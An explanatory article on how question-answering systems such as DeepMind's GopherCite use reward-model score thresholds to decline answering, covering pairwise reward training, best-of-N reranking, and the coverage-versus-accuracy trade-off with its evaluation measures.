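# Declining to answer when the reward-model score is low

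## Reward models, reranking and the option to decline

A question-answering system that runs on a language model (a program that generates text in reply to a prompt) can decline to answer when its best attempt looks too weak. It can judge the attempt with a reward model, a neural network that learns from human comparisons of answers and gives each answer a reward score, which should be higher for answers people would prefer. The designers choose a threshold, and if the best available answer scores below it, the system replies "I don't know", which is called an abstention. The best-known system of this kind is GopherCite, a research model from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, which Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) presented in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*.

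Designers want the option to decline because language models produce false statements in the same fluent tone as true ones. In *GopherCite*, DeepMind's announcement of the system, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) give an example in which Gopher, the system's underlying language model, was asked how many times Lake Placid, New York, had hosted the Winter Olympics. Gopher listed 1932, 1936 and 1980, with no sign that 1936 was doubtful. Lake Placid hosted the Games only in 1932 and 1980.

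Suppose someone asks a harder question, such as how many people watched the opening ceremony at Lake Placid in 1932. The language model writes four candidate answers, and the reward model scores each one. The candidates and scores here are made up.

| Candidate answer | Reward score |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 people. | 0.4 |
| More than 10,000 people. | −0.6 |
| The ceremony took place in February. | −1.1 |
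| Lake Placid has hosted the Games twice. | −1.6 |

The designers have set the threshold at 1.0. "About 4,000 people" has the highest score of the four candidates, but it scores only 0.4, so the system discards them all and replies "I don't know". If the user had asked the easier question of how often the village has hosted the Games, the answer "Twice, in 1932 and 1980" might have scored 2.1, and the system would have shown it. The system never looks up the size of the crowd. It relies on a network's estimate of how people would judge each answer, so the procedure works only as well as the network predicts those judgments.

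### Learning from pairs of answers

Most reward models learn from comparisons in which annotators see a question with two answers and pick the one they prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a faster variant in which each annotator ranks between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer, which gave a value to every possible next piece of text, has been replaced with one that gives a single number to the whole answer.

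The link between scores and choices comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden strength p, always above zero, and a judge picks item A over item B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the form that reward models use. Write each strength as e raised to the power of a score r, divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the top, and only the difference between the two scores remains:

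P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compares the idea to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

In the Lake Placid example, the top two candidates score 0.4 and −0.6. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that an annotator would choose "About 4,000 people" over "More than 10,000 people" 73% of the time. The gap between the first and last candidates is 2, which raises the prediction to 88%. Two answers with equal scores get 50% each.

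Training compares these predictions with what annotators chose. For each pair the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the annotator chose "About 4,000 people", and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the annotator chose the other answer. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs. Each pair affects the gap between its two scores in proportion to the probability the network gave to the answer the annotator rejected, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the pairs the network got wrong have more effect. Annotators sometimes call a tie. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI system that answers questions with the help of a web browser, treated a tie as a 50% label, which pulls the two scores together.

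Since only differences enter the formula, adding 100 to every score would change neither the predictions nor the loss. The data therefore don't determine the zero point, and developers set it by convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) shifted the scores so that its reference summaries of Reddit posts averaged zero. The InstructGPT developers shifted theirs so that answers written by their annotators averaged zero. So a score of 0.4 does not mean a 40% chance of being right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, states more generally that a raw score is not an absolute utility.

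For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, however, developers can train the network on single answers labeled "correct" or "incorrect". Lambert calls the result an outcome reward model, and it estimates the probability that an answer is correct.

### Choosing an answer, training on the score, declining

The simplest thing to do with a reward model is to rerank. The language model samples N answers to a question x, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score:

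y* = the answer y among y₁, …, y_N with the largest r(x, y)

Best-of-N reranking samples N answers to a question and returns the one the reward model scores highest. WebGPT's developers used it with N at 4, 16 or 64, and noted that it requires no additional training but more computation for each question. Each additional sample helps less than the last. Suppose that one sampled answer in ten is good, that the samples are independent, and that the reward model always ranks a good answer above a bad one. The chance of returning a good answer is then 10% with one sample, 81% (1 − 0.9^16) with 16, and 99.9% with 64. Real reward models make ranking errors, so these figures are upper limits.

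Reinforcement learning uses the same score to change the language model itself. In the InstructGPT set-up the model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and the round ends. Over many rounds an algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. A reward model has learned from a limited range of texts, though, and its scores become less trustworthy as the answers move away from that range. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives the full reward as

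R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_new(y|x) / π_start(y|x)]

Here π_new(y|x) is the probability that the language model in training gives to answer y, π_start(y|x) is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely loses 0.1 × ln 20, about 0.3 points. The penalty also stops the model from giving the same kind of answer to every question. After training, the language model can answer without the reward model, whereas reranking needs the reward model for every question.

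Declining adds one step to reranking. The system finds the best candidate y* and returns it only if r(x, y*) reaches the threshold. GopherCite uses one global threshold for all questions. Menick and colleagues trained the language model always to answer directly and left declining to the threshold, which an operator can change without retraining anything. They contrast this with WebGPT, whose training demonstrations included evasive answers, so the model could learn to write them itself.

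The option to decline is older than large language models. Researchers who work on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, call it the reject option and call a program that uses it a selective predictor. The idea reached language models through selective question answering, in which a system attempts a question only when some measure of confidence is high enough.

A global threshold requires more of the reward score than reranking does. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines a reward model by a single property, that a higher-scoring response to a fixed prompt is preferable to a lower-scoring one. That is enough to choose among four answers about the crowd at the 1932 Olympics, but a global threshold also requires a score of 1.2 on that question to mean the same as it does on a question about tax law.

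An example in Lambert's textbook uses scores for four answers to each of five prompts to show two ways of selecting answers as training data. The best answers to the five prompts score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Selecting the best answer per prompt keeps one from each. Selecting the five highest scores overall keeps two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, because this method compares scores across prompts. Using a threshold to decide when to decline also compares scores across prompts. With a threshold of 0.65, a system would answer the first four prompts and decline the fifth.

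Adding 0.1 to all four scores for the fifth prompt changes neither which answer is best nor the predicted preference between any two of them. The training loss does not change either, because each training pair consists of two answers to one prompt and the added 0.1 cancels out. But the best score is now 0.7, so the system answers. The pairwise loss therefore does not determine how high the scores for one question should be relative to those for another. Because a single network scores all questions, its scores may be comparable enough across questions for a threshold to work, but this needs to be tested.

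Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, trace the same gap to annotators having to choose between two answers even when both are bad. The data then record which answer was better but not whether either was acceptable, so best-of-N can return the least bad of a poor set. Rho and Lee propose giving annotators an outside option, which lets them reject every candidate. Rejection has a fixed score of zero, and an answer's score is the log odds that an annotator would choose it over rejecting everything. A lone candidate that scores 0.4 therefore has a 60% chance of acceptance, and any answer that scores above zero counts as acceptable.

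Under this scheme, the standard for acceptance can vary with the question. It presumably should, because people forgive small errors in a creative piece that they would not forgive in a factual answer. The scheme requires new annotations, though, because ordinary comparison data do not record whether an annotator would reject both answers.

### Abstention, hedged answers and safety refusals

An abstention makes no claim about the matter. In reply to the question about the crowd at Lake Placid, "I don't know" is an abstention, while "I'm not certain, but I think about 4,000 people watched" is a hedged answer. The hedged answer contains a figure that can be right or wrong, and a user may well remember the figure and forget the doubt. Researchers therefore count a hedged answer, but not an abstention, as an attempt at the question.

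A safety refusal has a different cause. If someone asks how to make a nerve agent and the system replies "I can't help with that", the language model may be able to answer correctly, but its developers have trained it not to because the answer could cause harm.

*Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention broadly as the refusal to answer a query, including refusals over potential harm. It also counts expressions of uncertainty. Its example of partial abstention, "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...", would be called a hedged answer under a narrower definition. The survey usefully separates three grounds for declining: the question may be ambiguous or beyond what anyone could know, the model may not be confident enough in its answer, or the request or the answer may conflict with human values. Each ground has its own function,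 with values between 0 and 1, and the system's designer decides how to combine them.

Annotators may mark an answer down for being false, irrelevant or offensive, and the reward model combines all of these into a single score. A system that replies "I don't know" whenever the score falls below a threshold will therefore sometimes do so when the problem isn't a lack of knowledge.

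## How GopherCite declines to answer, and what it gained

GopherCite has to support every answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page, which makes its answers easier to judge. In the example that Menick and colleagues published with their announcement, the question was how many times Lake Placid has hosted the Winter Olympics. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage that gives both years. A network given only the question and answer would need to have learned something about the history of the Games to assess the answer, but a judge who has the passage only needs to check that it supports the claim.

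### From the question to the reply

The system sends the user's question unchanged to Google Search and retrieves up to ten pages. Many pages are too long for the language model's context window, so the system keeps only the text around the snippet in Google's results.

The generator, the language model that writes the candidate answers, is a version of Gopher with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The system cycles through the pages, giving the generator one page at a time and drawing one candidate each time, until it has enough. With ten pages and 64 candidates, each page yields six or seven.

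Every candidate consists of a claim, the page's title and a quotation, in that order. While the generator writes the quotation, the software blocks any piece of text that would not continue a passage on the page. This should stop the generator from inventing quotations, though it can still pick one unrelated to the claim. The early software missed some cases, so Menick and colleagues also penalized misquotation during reinforcement learning.

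A separate reward model then scores the candidates. If the best one reaches the threshold, the user sees the claim with its quotation. Otherwise, the user sees "I don't know". The reward model has 7 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as the generator. The smaller size is reasonable because checking a claim against a quotation should take less knowledge than finding the answer.

The reward model's input does not include the rest of the page, because the human raters judged the quotation alone and the researchers wanted the model to have the same information as the raters. Its score therefore cannot reflect whether the next paragraph contradicts the quotation, or whether another of the ten pages gives a different answer.

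The best score can be low because the search returned no relevant page, because the generator failed to extract the answer from a page that contained it, or because the reward model scored a good candidate too low. The user gets the same "I don't know" in each case and cannot tell whether rephrasing the question would help.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of how open language models respond to stated scoring rules, still uses a threshold outside the language model as a point of comparison. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), the threshold is a probability. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 points, a wrong one loses 0.85 and an abstention earns nothing, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 85%. GopherCite's threshold is only a point on the reward model's own scale, and an operator sets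 it according to how often the system should decline.

### Training the generator and the reward model

There was no suitable collection of answers with quotations, so the researchers made one. They gave the original Gopher a few worked examples, had it write tens of thousands of answers with quotations, and asked people to rate them. They trained the generator on the answers that raters approved, then collected ratings of its new answers and trained it again. They went through this cycle four times with short factual questions and twice more with questions that need an explanation.

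The raters came from a crowdsourcing platform, lived in the UK, spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. For each question they saw two answers and marked whether each was plausible and whether it was supported. An answer is plausible if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation, and supported if it comes with a quotation that is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true. GopherCite's measure of a good answer, supported and plausible (S&P), requires both.

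An answer can be plausible without being supported by its quotation, and the reverse also happens. When asked about the day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", GopherCite gave "Saturday 17th March, 1977" and quoted lines that contain no date. Raters found the answer plausible but unsupported. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, it said that they are the only fruit that do, and quoted a page with the same statement. Raters found that answer supported but not plausible, because it doesn't explain why the seeds are on the outside.

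Raters then chose the better of the two answers. If only one was S&P, they were told to prefer it. If both or neither qualified, they could choose based on helpfulness, brevity and fluency, or declare a tie. This rule brings the comparisons close to measuring what the threshold is supposed to protect. But when two answers are equally well supported, the reward model mostly learns about style from comparing them.

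To find careful raters, the researchers rated 20 pairs of answers themselves and gave the same pairs to 100 people. Candidates had to agree with the researchers at least 85% of the time, excluding ties, both on whether answers were supported and plausible and on which answer was better. Only 24 passed, but three more rounds brought the pool to 113 people, who supplied all the human ratings for training. Such screening makes the ratings more consistent, but the reward model therefore learned to predict the judgments of people who read the task as the researchers did, and ordinary users may judge differently.

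The reward model trained on 33,242 pairs of answers:

| Source of the questions | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Natural Questions, real queries to Google | 17,954 |
| FEVER, a fact-checking dataset | 5,817 |
| ELI5, questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" | 5,338 |
| TriviaQA, a question-answering dataset | 3,856 |
| SQuAD, a question-answering dataset | 277 |

The researchers generated the FEVER comparisons automatically, without raters. FEVER contains claims that people have labeled as supported or refuted by evidence from Wikipedia. One method turns a claim into a question that begins "Is it true that" and pairs a "yes" with a "no", both with the same quotation. The FEVER label determines which answer counts as better. Another pairs an answer that has its proper quotation with the same answer followed by random sentences, so the reward model has to use the quotation to get the pair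 right. The researchers rated 50 of the converted pairs themselves and agreed with the automatic choice 87% of the time.

The reward model learned two tasks at once. It predicted which answer raters preferred, with the usual pairwise loss and with ties counted as 50%. It also predicted, for each single answer, whether raters had judged it S&P. Training reduced the average of the two losses:

total loss = ½ × (loss on preferences + loss on S&P judgments)

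The S&P task may matter for abstention because it can supply the comparison across questions that the pairwise loss lacks. Suppose raters see two well-supported answers about goats and two unsupported ones about tax law, and one answer in each pair is slightly better. The preference data look the same for both questions, and only the S&P labels record that both goat answers are good and both tax answers are bad. Since one network predicts both the preferences and the S&P labels, training on these labels may have made reward scores more comparable across questions. This is a guess, because Menick and colleagues report no reward model trained without the S&P task. They describe applying their threshold to the reward model's score, and they report no variant that uses the S&P prediction instead.

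### The test questions

The researchers tested GopherCite on small sets of questions because people had to judge every answer. They started with the 7,830 development questions in *Natural Questions*. They removed any whose wording, answer or Wikipedia page also appeared in the training data, and kept only those with both a short answer and a longer passage containing it, which left 307. Raters could skip questions, so the final comparison covers the 115 for which every system had a rated answer.

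These filters limit what the test can show about declining. Natural Questions annotators marked a question as having no answer when they found none on the page they were given, and the filters removed those questions. Because every remaining question has a known answer, the experiment measures whether the threshold catches GopherCite's bad answers to answerable questions. It doesn't measure how the threshold handles questions that no available page can answer, where "I don't know" would be the best reply.

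For ELI5, the researchers kept questions whose top-rated Reddit answer contained a link and was neither very long nor very short. They drew 150 at random and reported results for 121. They acknowledge that this filtering favors well-posed questions that a source can support, so the results probably overstate how well the system would do on typical ELI5 questions.

Several people judged each answer and the majority decided, with ties counting against the answer. On Natural Questions, the judges came from the same screened pool that had supplied the training data, so the reward model had already learned from that pool's judgments. The judges on ELI5 were new, so that result is better evidence that the reward score reflects more than one group's habits.

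### Results with and without abstention

The table shows the share of answers that raters judged S&P when each system had to answer every question, with 90% confidence intervals. The supervised generator was trained only on highly rated answers, and the RL generator was also trained with reinforcement learning.

| System | Natural Questions (115) | ELI5 (121) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, first answer | 50.4% ± 7.7 | 36.4% ± 7.2 |
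| RL, first answer | 60.9% ± 7.5 | 46.3% ± 7.5 |
| Supervised, best of 64 | 80.0% ± 6.1 | 57.9% ± 7.4 |
| RL, best of 64 (Natural Questions) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8% ± 6.7 | 66.9% ± 7.0 |
| Human-written answer and evidence | 83.5% ± 5.7 | no figure |

Much of the gain comes from reranking, before the system declines anything. On Natural Questions, letting the reward model choose among 64 answers raises the supervised generator's score from 50.4% to 80.0%. The RL generator gives better first answers but gains less from reranking. Menick and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning made its answers more alike, which leaves less to choose from, and because the generator was trained on four times as many ELI5 questions as Natural Questions. They chose 64 and 16 candidates because those numbers did best on the same two test sets, so the best figures in the table may be slightly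 too high.

To measure the effect of declining, the researchers took the best system for each question set and varied the threshold. With a higher threshold, the system answers fewer questions, but a larger share of its answers should be good. When it attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers on Natural Questions and more than 80% on ELI5 were S&P. If it had declined 30% of the questions at random, the expected rates would have stayed at 80% and 67%.

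Without abstention, 92 of GopherCite's 115 answers on Natural Questions were good and 23 were bad. At 70% coverage, it attempted about 80 questions and 90% of its answers were good. That left about eight bad answers, but the system also withheld about 20 good ones. On ELI5, the number of bad answers fell from 40 to about 17. This is a large improvement for a user who would otherwise trust whatever the system displays.

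The direction of the result is more reliable than the exact percentages. With only about 80 attempted questions, the 90% figure is uncertain by several points. The researchers also traced each curve on the evaluation questions, so the 70% point uses whatever threshold 70% of those questions passed. An operator has to fix the threshold before new questions arrive, so both coverage and quality may differ.

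Each curve also covers a single dataset and a single generator. Within each dataset, the reward score separates better answers from worse ones, which the pairwise loss alone does not guarantee. But the threshold that gives 70% coverage on Natural Questions could give quite different coverage on ELI5, so the results do not show that one fixed threshold would work for a mixture of short factual questions and requests for an explanation.

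### The comparison with people

At 70% coverage, GopherCite's rate on Natural Questions exceeds the 83.5% for human-written answers, but the human figure covers all 115 questions. It comes from the short answers and supporting passages that annotators selected when they built the dataset. The annotators had no option to withhold the answers they were least sure of, and their rate would probably have risen too if they had. The researchers left a comparison with people who can decline to future work. When GopherCite also has to answer every question, it scores 80.0%, and the gap to the human figure is smaller than the margin of error on either number.

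ELI5 has no S&P rate for human answers, because Reddit answers don't come with a quotation to check. The researchers instead merged GopherCite's claims and quotations into ordinary prose and asked raters to choose between the result and the top Reddit answers. Raters preferred the RL system's answers 42.9% of the time, with ties counted as half. They based many of these choices on the answers' structure rather than their content.

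An S&P rate also does not measure accuracy, since a quotation can support a false claim. The announcement by Menick and colleagues goes further than the measurement when it describes GopherCite as answering about 80% of fact-seeking questions "correctly". Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* that he thought false answers were quite rare among those rated S&P, but he did not think the team had computed a good estimate.

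The measure can also count a correct answer as a failure. When the researchers paired the annotators' answers with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia page, only 3.5% of the results were S&P. When they used the sentence that best matched the words of the question and answer, 51.3% were. A reward model that has learned these judgments should therefore give a low score to a correct answer with a poor quotation, so GopherCite may say "I don't know" even when it has found the correct answer.

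### Reward scores compared with likelihoods

A language model writes an answer piece by piece and assigns a probability to each piece. The product of these probabilities is the answer's likelihood, which could serve as a measure of confidence and would spare developers from collecting human ratings for a reward model. The researchers therefore compared a threshold on the reward score with thresholds on the supervised generator's likelihood and the RL generator's likelihood.

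Menick and colleagues applied all three methods to the same answers, which the reward model had already selected. The methods therefore give identical results at full coverage and differ only in the order in which they drop questions as the threshold rises. This separates the decision to decline from the choice among candidate answers, but it doesn't show how a system would perform if it used likelihood for both.

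The reward score gave better results than either likelihood. The paper shows the comparison as curves, without a figure for the gap, so it is hard to say how much better the reward score did. With 115 and 121 questions, small differences between the curves could be due to chance.

There is good reason to expect likelihood to do worse, because it measures how predictable a text is, and a correct answer can be unpredictable simply because it has many possible wordings. "Two", "twice" and "in 1932 and 1980" all answer the Lake Placid question correctly, and they share the probability among them. Likelihood also falls as answers get longer. If every piece has a probability of 0.8, an answer of ten pieces has a likelihood of about 11%, while one of forty pieces has about 0.01%, so a threshold on the product would decline long answers whatever their quality. Averaging the logarithm of the probability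 over the pieces removes this effect, since both answers get the same average. The researchers plotted both versions in an appendix.

The appendix also includes a second reward model with the same architecture, trained on 4,000 additional ELI5 comparisons. The first model had selected the answers and provided the reward in reinforcement learning, so answers it overrated were more likely to be selected, and it would overrate them again when its scores were used to decide whether to decline. Scoring the selected answers with the second model is only a partial check on this problem, because the two models share most of their training and may make many of the same mistakes. Menick and colleagues plot the curves for both models but do not conclude which is better.

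### Low quality and uncertainty

Irving told AXRP that the results came from "just a pure reward model that doesn't have a special notion of uncertainty". A reward score estimates how good an answer is, but not how reliable that estimate is. Suppose two answers both score 0.4, so a threshold treats them the same way. The reward model was trained on thousands of answers like the first, which raters usually found mediocre. The second answers a question unlike anything in the training data, so its score is little better than a guess.

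The usual way to measure how reliable a reward model's score is is to train several reward models and see how much they disagree. If five models give one answer scores between 0.3 and 0.5, and another answer scores between −1.5 and 2.3, the second answer's score deserves less trust. But training several copies of a large model takes a lot of compute. Irving and Adam Gleave tried training several reward models from the same pretrained starting point, but the resulting uncertainty estimates were only weakly related to the models' errors. Irving thought the shared starting point might be part of the reason.

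He still expected better estimates of uncertainty to make declining work better. In the interview he distinguished between doubt that more information could remove and doubt that would remain, such as when raters disagree about an answer because their tastes differ. He said a system that can only answer or decline immediately doesn't need to tell the two apart. The distinction becomes useful when a system can gather more information before deciding. GopherCite sends each question to the search engine only once, so its only alternative to answering is to decline.

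## The trade-off between coverage and accuracy

When GopherCite replies "I don't know", it withholds either a bad answer or a good one. Raising the reward-score threshold withholds more of both. Whether a higher threshold is worthwhile depends on how well the score separates good answers from bad ones and on how much harm a bad answer does.

### Coverage and selective risk

Suppose a system has a scored answer to each of N questions, and raters have judged each answer good or bad. Three quantities describe the result at a given threshold:

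coverage = questions attempted / N

selective accuracy = good answers shown / questions attempted

selective risk = 1 − selective accuracy

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines selective risk more generally as the average loss over the attempted questions, where each loss is between 0 and 1. If the loss is 0 for a good answer and 1 for a bad one, this definition gives the formula above.

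A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. The table shows one for ten made-up answers, seven good and three bad. Each row gives the selective risk when the system attempts that question and all the ones above it. The "perfect ranking" column puts the seven good answers first, and the "random" column gives the expected risk if the system declined questions at random.

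| Score | Rating | Coverage | Risk, this score | Risk, perfect ranking | Risk, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | good | 10% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 2.1 | good | 20% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 1.9 | good | 30% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 1.6 | bad | 40% | 25% | 0% | 30% |
| 1.3 | good | 50% | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| 1.1 | good | 60% | 17% | 0% | 30% |
| 0.8 | good | 70% | 14% | 0% | 30% |
| 0.5 | bad | 80% | 25% | 13% | 30% |
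| 0.1 | good | 90% | 22% | 22% | 30% |
| −0.7 | bad | 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

With a threshold of 1.0, the system attempts six questions and gets five right, so its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 17%. A perfect ranking would make no mistakes up to 70% coverage. Beyond that, only wrong answers are left, so the risk rises. The three curves meet at full coverage, where the ranking makes no difference.

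Raising the threshold can increase the risk. Going from 0.8 to 1.6 cuts coverage from 70% to 40% but raises the risk from 14% to 25%, because the three answers that drop out are all good and the bad one, which scores 1.6, stays. Such fluctuations tend to even out over thousands of questions, but they may not over the 115 or 121 questions in the GopherCite tests.

### How many good answers GopherCite withholds

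At 70% coverage, GopherCite's share of good answers rose from 80% to about 90% on Natural Questions and from 67% to about 80% on ELI5. The table converts these percentages into answers per 100 questions and compares the reward-score threshold with declining 30 questions at random. The percentages are rounded, so each count could be off by a few answers.

| Per 100 questions, at 70% coverage | Good shown | Bad shown | Good withheld | Bad withheld |
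|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, reward score | 63 | 7 | 17 | 13 |
| Natural Questions, random | 56 | 14 | 24 | 6 |
| ELI5, reward score | 56 | 14 | 11 | 19 |
| ELI5, random | 47 | 23 | 20 | 10 |

On Natural Questions, more than half of the "I don't know" replies replaced an answer that raters would have accepted. The system withheld 17 good answers and 13 bad ones. The trade-off was much better on ELI5, where it withheld 11 good answers and 19 bad ones.

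Declining improved accuracy more on ELI5 because more of the answers there were bad, not because the reward model ranked them better. At 70% coverage, a perfect ranking would have reached 100% selective accuracy on Natural Questions and about 96% on ELI5, where it would still have had to show three bad answers. GopherCite gained 10 of a possible 20 points on Natural Questions and 13 of a possible 29 on ELI5, so by this standard the reward score did about equally well on both.

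### The cost of a bad answer

To decide whether 17 good answers are a fair price for stopping 13 bad ones, an operator has to say how bad a bad answer is. Let a good answer be worth 1, an abstention 0 and a bad answer −c. If c is 3, one bad answer cancels out three good ones. When an answer has probability p of being good, the expected value of showing it is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−c) = p(1 + c) − c

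This is above zero, the value of an abstention, only if

p > c / (1 + c)

The system should answer when its chance of being right exceeds 50% if c is 1, 75% if c is 3, and 90% if c is 9.

The idea comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes an optimal rejection rule and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. For example, if a system answers only when its chance of being correct is above 75%, about a quarter of its answers right at the cut-off are wrong. Declining four more of these prevents one wrong answer and withholds three correct ones, on average. The two effects balance when c is 3, meaning that preventing one wrong answer is worth as much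 as giving three correct ones.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of input. A raw reward score is not a probability, so an operator cannot compare it with c / (1 + c), but can still use the counts above to compare one setting of GopherCite with another.

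If a good answer is worth 1 and a bad answer does c units of harm, answering all of 100 Natural Questions is worth 80 − 20c, and the 70% setting is worth 63 − 7c. The 70% setting is therefore better when c exceeds about 1.3. On ELI5, the values are 67 − 33c and 56 − 14c, so the 70% setting is better when c exceeds about 0.6. If a bad answer does as much harm as a good answer does good (c = 1), using the threshold is better on ELI5 but worse on Natural Questions.

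There is also an upper limit on c, because declining every question is worth 0. The 70% setting beats that only if c is below 9 on Natural Questions and below 4 on ELI5. At c = 3, the 70% setting is worth 42 on Natural Questions, and answering everything is worth 20. On ELI5, the 70% setting is worth 14 and answering everything is worth −32, so users would be better off with no system than with one that always answers.

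These limits depend on the rounding. If selective accuracy on Natural Questions were 92% instead of 90%, the lower limit would drop from 1.3 to 1.1, and at 88% it would rise to 1.6. Also, 70% is not necessarily the best coverage for any particular c. Overall, 57% of the 30 withheld answers were good, but those just below the threshold were probably good more often, and a slightly lower threshold would have included them.

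The average value per question is also coverage × (1 + c) × (selective accuracy − c / (1 + c)), so a system is better than declining every question only if its selective accuracy exceeds the cut-off for p. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, a separate component trained to judge a model's answers met this condition on TriviaQA but not on NQ-Open. On TriviaQA, it raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9%, compared with using the model's own confidence, and lowered selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. Raising a threshold always reduces coverage, so this improvement came from the new score producing a better trade-off curve. On NQ-Open, the component also did better than the model's own confidence, but its average value was still below that of declining every question.

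Treating an abstention as free is generous, because the user still needs an answer and has to look elsewhere. It is also unrealistic to give every mistake the same cost. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, let the cost of an error vary by question and charge a separate cost r for declining a question that has an answer. The rule then becomes

p ≥ (c − r) / (1 + c)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9 and an abstention loses 2, the system should answer when it is at least 70% confident. The threshold would be 90% if abstentions lost nothing. On Natural Questions, if each of GopherCite's 30 abstentions per 100 questions lost 0.2 points, answering only the other 70 would score higher than answering all 100 only if a wrong answer lost more than about 1.8 points.

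Lei and colleagues collected 15,000 questions, half of which call for a refusal because they lack information or rest on a false premise. To decide how heavily each failure should count, language models compared questions in groups of four and picked the ones where a failure would matter most and least, and people checked a selection. Of the 20 recent models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions and Gemini 3.6 Flash only 62%. But Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 92% of the questions that called for it, against 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored higher on the benchmark's overall measure of utility (0.82 against 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1). Ranking the two by accuracy alone would therefore put them in the wrong order for anyone who weighs failures as the benchmark does. Turning on extended reasoning made four models better at answering and worse at refusing, with no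 consistent gain in utility. Because half of its questions call for refusal, the benchmark favors cautious models more than a typical stream of user questions might.

Some operators can't put a number on c but can say how much risk they will accept. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) defines the best system in this case as the one with the highest coverage among those whose selective risk stays under a target. For the ten answers in the first table, a target of 15% allows 70% coverage.

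### Summary measures and how they mislead

Researchers who compare many scores usually want one number instead of a whole curve. The most common is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes it as an average:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

Here R_i is the selective risk on the i highest-scoring answers. Averaging the risk columns of the first table gives 0.153 for the actual score, 0.065 for a perfect ranking and 0.30 for declining at random. Lower is better, but even a perfect ranking averages above zero if some answers are bad.

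To correct for this, *excess* AURC subtracts the perfect ranking's area, leaving 0.088 in the example. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) also divides by the gap between the random and perfect rankings' areas, which gives 0.38 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is random. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) defines the prediction-rejection ratio as the share of the perfect ranking's improvement over random that a score achieves, so on this scale 1 is perfect and 0 is random. The comparison of GopherCite's gain with the largest possible gain applied the same idea at a single coverage.

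AURC gives a lot of weight to bad answers with high scores, because they count in every R from their rank downward. In the first table, the bad answer in fourth place adds 1/4 + 1/5 + … + 1/10, or 1.10, to a total of 1.53, while the one in last place adds only 0.1. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this can make the worse system look better.

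Two hypothetical systems each answer 20 questions and rank their answers by score, highest first. System A has three bad answers, ranked 1st, 19th and 20th. System B has four, ranked 9th, 12th, 15th and 16th. A is more accurate overall (85% against 80%), and its score is very slightly better at ranking good answers above bad ones. Yet A has a much worse AURC (0.19 against 0.10, where lower is better). Almost all of A's area comes from the bad answer ranked first.

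Traub and colleagues instead propose averaging the share of *all* questions for which the system shows a bad answer. In the first table, at 70% coverage, that share is one in ten instead of one in seven. The resulting measure, AUGRC, is 0.054 for A and 0.075 for B, so it favors A. On five of six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which three of 13 confidence scores ranked highest. In one comparison on small photographs, a few high-confidence errors out of 446 had a large effect on AURC, and many of those photographs were ambiguous or wrongly labeled. The same could easily happen with human ratings of answers, where a single doubtful judgment near the top of the ranking would shift the result.

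However, AURC ranks A and B correctly at low coverage. Up to 40% coverage, B shows no bad answers, while A always shows one. From 60% coverage upward, A shows fewer bad answers than B. An operator who plans to answer only the safest third of questions should therefore choose B. No single number can show which is better at every coverage, because the two curves cross, and both AURC and AUGRC average over coverages the operator will never use.

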